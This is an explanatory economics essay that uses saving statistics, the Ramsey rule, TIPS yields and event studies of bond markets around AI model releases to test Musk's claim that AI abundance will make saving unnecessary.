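The US personal saving rate is the share of after-tax income that people do not spend. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at 3.5% for November 2025, down from around 5% that spring. That drop came before Musk told Dalio on 17 December that nobody would need to save, so his remark cannot have caused it. Even if the same drop had come a year later, the timing alone would have been poor evidence that he caused it.

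To measure Musk's influence, researchers would need to estimate how much people would have saved without his advice, using a comparison group of similar people who did not hear it. National statistics have no such group, because everyone in the country lived through the same events. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of more than 5%, which leaves people with less to save.

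AI can raise or lower saving. Someone whose shares have risen sharply in the AI boom may feel rich enough to save less, while someone who fears losing a job to AI may save more. If the two effects cancelled out, the national saving rate would not move even though millions of people had changed how much they saved.

Musk's own effect on saving is probably too small to detect. His October post drew 2.8 million views in its first day, and about 70 million Americans pay into 401(k)-type plans. If each view came from a different 401(k) saver and they all stopped contributing, the average contribution would fall by 4%, from 7.7% of pay to 7.4%, which would only undo the 2024 increase. Later views and press coverage reached more people, but hardly any of them can have stopped saving completely because of one sentence.

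Inertia can keep many workers saving for retirement even if they agree with Musk's post, because they would have to fill in a form to stop. Most Vanguard plans now enrol new workers automatically and take contributions from their pay unless they opt out. In 2024, 94% of eligible workers took part in these plans, compared with 64% in plans where workers had to sign up.

The standard US saving statistics record how much people put aside but not what they expect from AI. The surveys on nuclear war at least compared people who feared it with people who did not. A survey experiment could measure the effect of Musk's forecast on saving better than the national figures can. Researchers could show the forecast to half of a random sample, ask everyone how much they plan to save, and check payroll records a year later.

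### Why abundance should mean high interest rates

Bond prices offer a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation. In a simple model with no uncertainty, it follows a rule that economists call the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year, and g is the yearly growth of their spending. The last term, γ, measured caution in the earlier saving model. It also measures curvature, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

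Someone whose spending keeps pace with Musk's tenfold economy expects to spend 26% more next year. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, an extra dollar next year is worth only about 79 cents today, mostly because the person will be richer by then. The person will therefore lend a dollar only if repaid about $1.27 next year, a real interest rate of 27%. At γ = 2, the rule gives a rate of 53%.

If investors were sure of ten years of such growth, and expected to share in it, nobody would lend for ten years at 2%. People would try to borrow against their future wealth, and lenders would have no reason to accept a low rate.

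Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields are the closest thing to a market forecast of real interest rates. At the end of 2025, ten-year TIPS yielded about 1.9% and thirty-year TIPS about 2.6%. Yields can move by a point or so in an eventful year, but not by 25 points. A promise of $100 of today's buying power in ten years costs about $83 at a 1.9% yield, but would cost about $9 at 27%.

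Investors may think Musk's boom is possible but unlikely. The table shows the ten-year yield for different odds of the boom, assuming impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and spending growth of 1% a year if the boom never comes.

| Chance that spending grows tenfold in ten years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 100% | 27.2% |

A yield near 2% is very hard to reconcile with an 80% or even a 50% chance of such a boom. It does not rule out a 10% chance, because nobody observes impatience (ρ) directly. If ρ were zero instead of 1%, a 10% chance would give a yield of about 1.9%, almost exactly what TIPS paid at the end of 2025.

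Chow and colleagues used the same rule in their work on AI and asset prices. They say transformative AI has gone well if it raises world growth above 30% a year. With the same impatience and curvature, 30% growth gives a real interest rate of 31%. A risk of extinction would also raise the rate, because people would save less. A low rate is therefore evidence against both outcomes, while a high rate could reflect either.

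They also checked whether real rates follow growth in practice. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Professional forecasts from 89 countries gave a similar result. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a few decades and the ten-year periods overlap. Expected growth never reached 26% a year in any of these countries, so applying the rule to Musk's forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. Some other studies, many of them using shorter-term rates or different measures of inflation, have found a weak or negative link between real rates and growth.

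In the forum post where they first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets are badly underestimating it.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors had believed that AI would soon make everyone rich, impressive new models should have pushed real interest rates up.

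To test whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around them. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a movement as large as the real one would arise by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time with a 30-day window. A second test, which shifts the yield data backwards and forwards in time, gave 8% and 15%. The result is therefore fairly strong for the weeks closest to a release and weaker over longer periods.

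The fall in yields seems to depend on whether a release brought good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 releases, the forecasters' median date for general AI moved closer, and for 13 it moved further away. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where it moved closer. This pattern held when they dropped up to three releases at a time, but 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and many of the windows overlap.

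In a simple economic model where everyone shares in the economy's gains and losses, the average AI model release lowered either expected annual growth in spending by about 0.05 percentage points or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Neither interpretation fits Musk's forecast, but it would be odd for a better AI model to make investors expect slower growth, so several economists have looked for another explanation.

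Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, because Medicare costs depend mostly on how many people are 65 or older, and Social Security payments rise with prices once claimed. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's $32.1 trillion debt. With an extra half point a year, the debt would reach about 124% of the economy by 2055 instead of 172%.

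This is a modest version of Musk's warning that the country will go bankrupt without AI and robots. Kung and Paron acknowledge that Congress might give the windfall away, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Their calculation also cannot explain why yields would stay near 2% before a tenfold boom, because they assume that real rates eventually rise one for one with growth, as in the Ramsey rule with γ at 1.

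### Fast growth for a few people

Low interest rates are easier to reconcile with fast growth if most people expect to miss out on it. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, Maresca's model of workers who cannot buy shares shows safe interest rates falling at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. Maresca concludes that economists should be careful about inferring AI forecasts from bond yields.

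Maresca's earlier paper, by contrast, predicts that the race to build up wealth will push one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before the AI arrives, because lenders will want to be paid for handing over capital that would have earned them a place in the new economy. Unequal gains therefore raise interest rates in one of Maresca's models and lower them in the other, which shows how unsettled the theory is.

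The economist Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their owner can run, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This hints that the distribution of AI's gains matters, since investors might expect open models to spread them more widely. The evidence is thin, however, and Andrews and Farboodi's own results remain similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models in this period.

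The objection about unequal gains is a good defence of rapid AI growth, but it does little to support Musk's claim, because he predicts that everyone will have a high income. If investors shared that belief, they would expect ordinary savers to be rich too, and real rates should rise much as the simple rule implies. If investors instead expected a boom for the owners of AI and falling wages for everyone else, that would be a reason for workers to save more.

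Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". Interest rates could stay low through a boom if new products kept extra money valuable, but savings would then stay useful too, which again contradicts Musk's claim.

### Whether the bond market is wrong

Musk can be right only if investors are mistaken, and they may be. In January 2021 bond prices implied US inflation of about 2% a year over the next five years, but consumer prices rose 9% in the year to June 2022. Investors have misjudged AI too. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, rose more than tenfold between the end of 2022 and mid-2025, so the people who sold them in 2022 had badly underestimated demand.

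Someone who is sure the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds or take out a large fixed-rate loan. If other investors came to agree with Musk, bond prices would collapse and the bet would pay off long before money lost its importance. But the bet could lose money for years before then, and few funds have clients patient enough to wait until 2036. Prices may therefore adjust slowly even if some investors already agree with Musk, which makes bond prices weaker evidence against his view but not evidence for it.

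Enthusiasm for AI is much easier to see in the stock market. Large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that this spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth for the whole economy, but with great uncertainty.

But high share prices can reflect profits that AI companies take from other businesses or from their customers' wage bills, even if the economy never grows tenfold or provides everyone with an income. Some people may also be buying AI shares as insurance against displacement, as in Chen's model, and so saving because they, like Musk, expect AI to have large effects.
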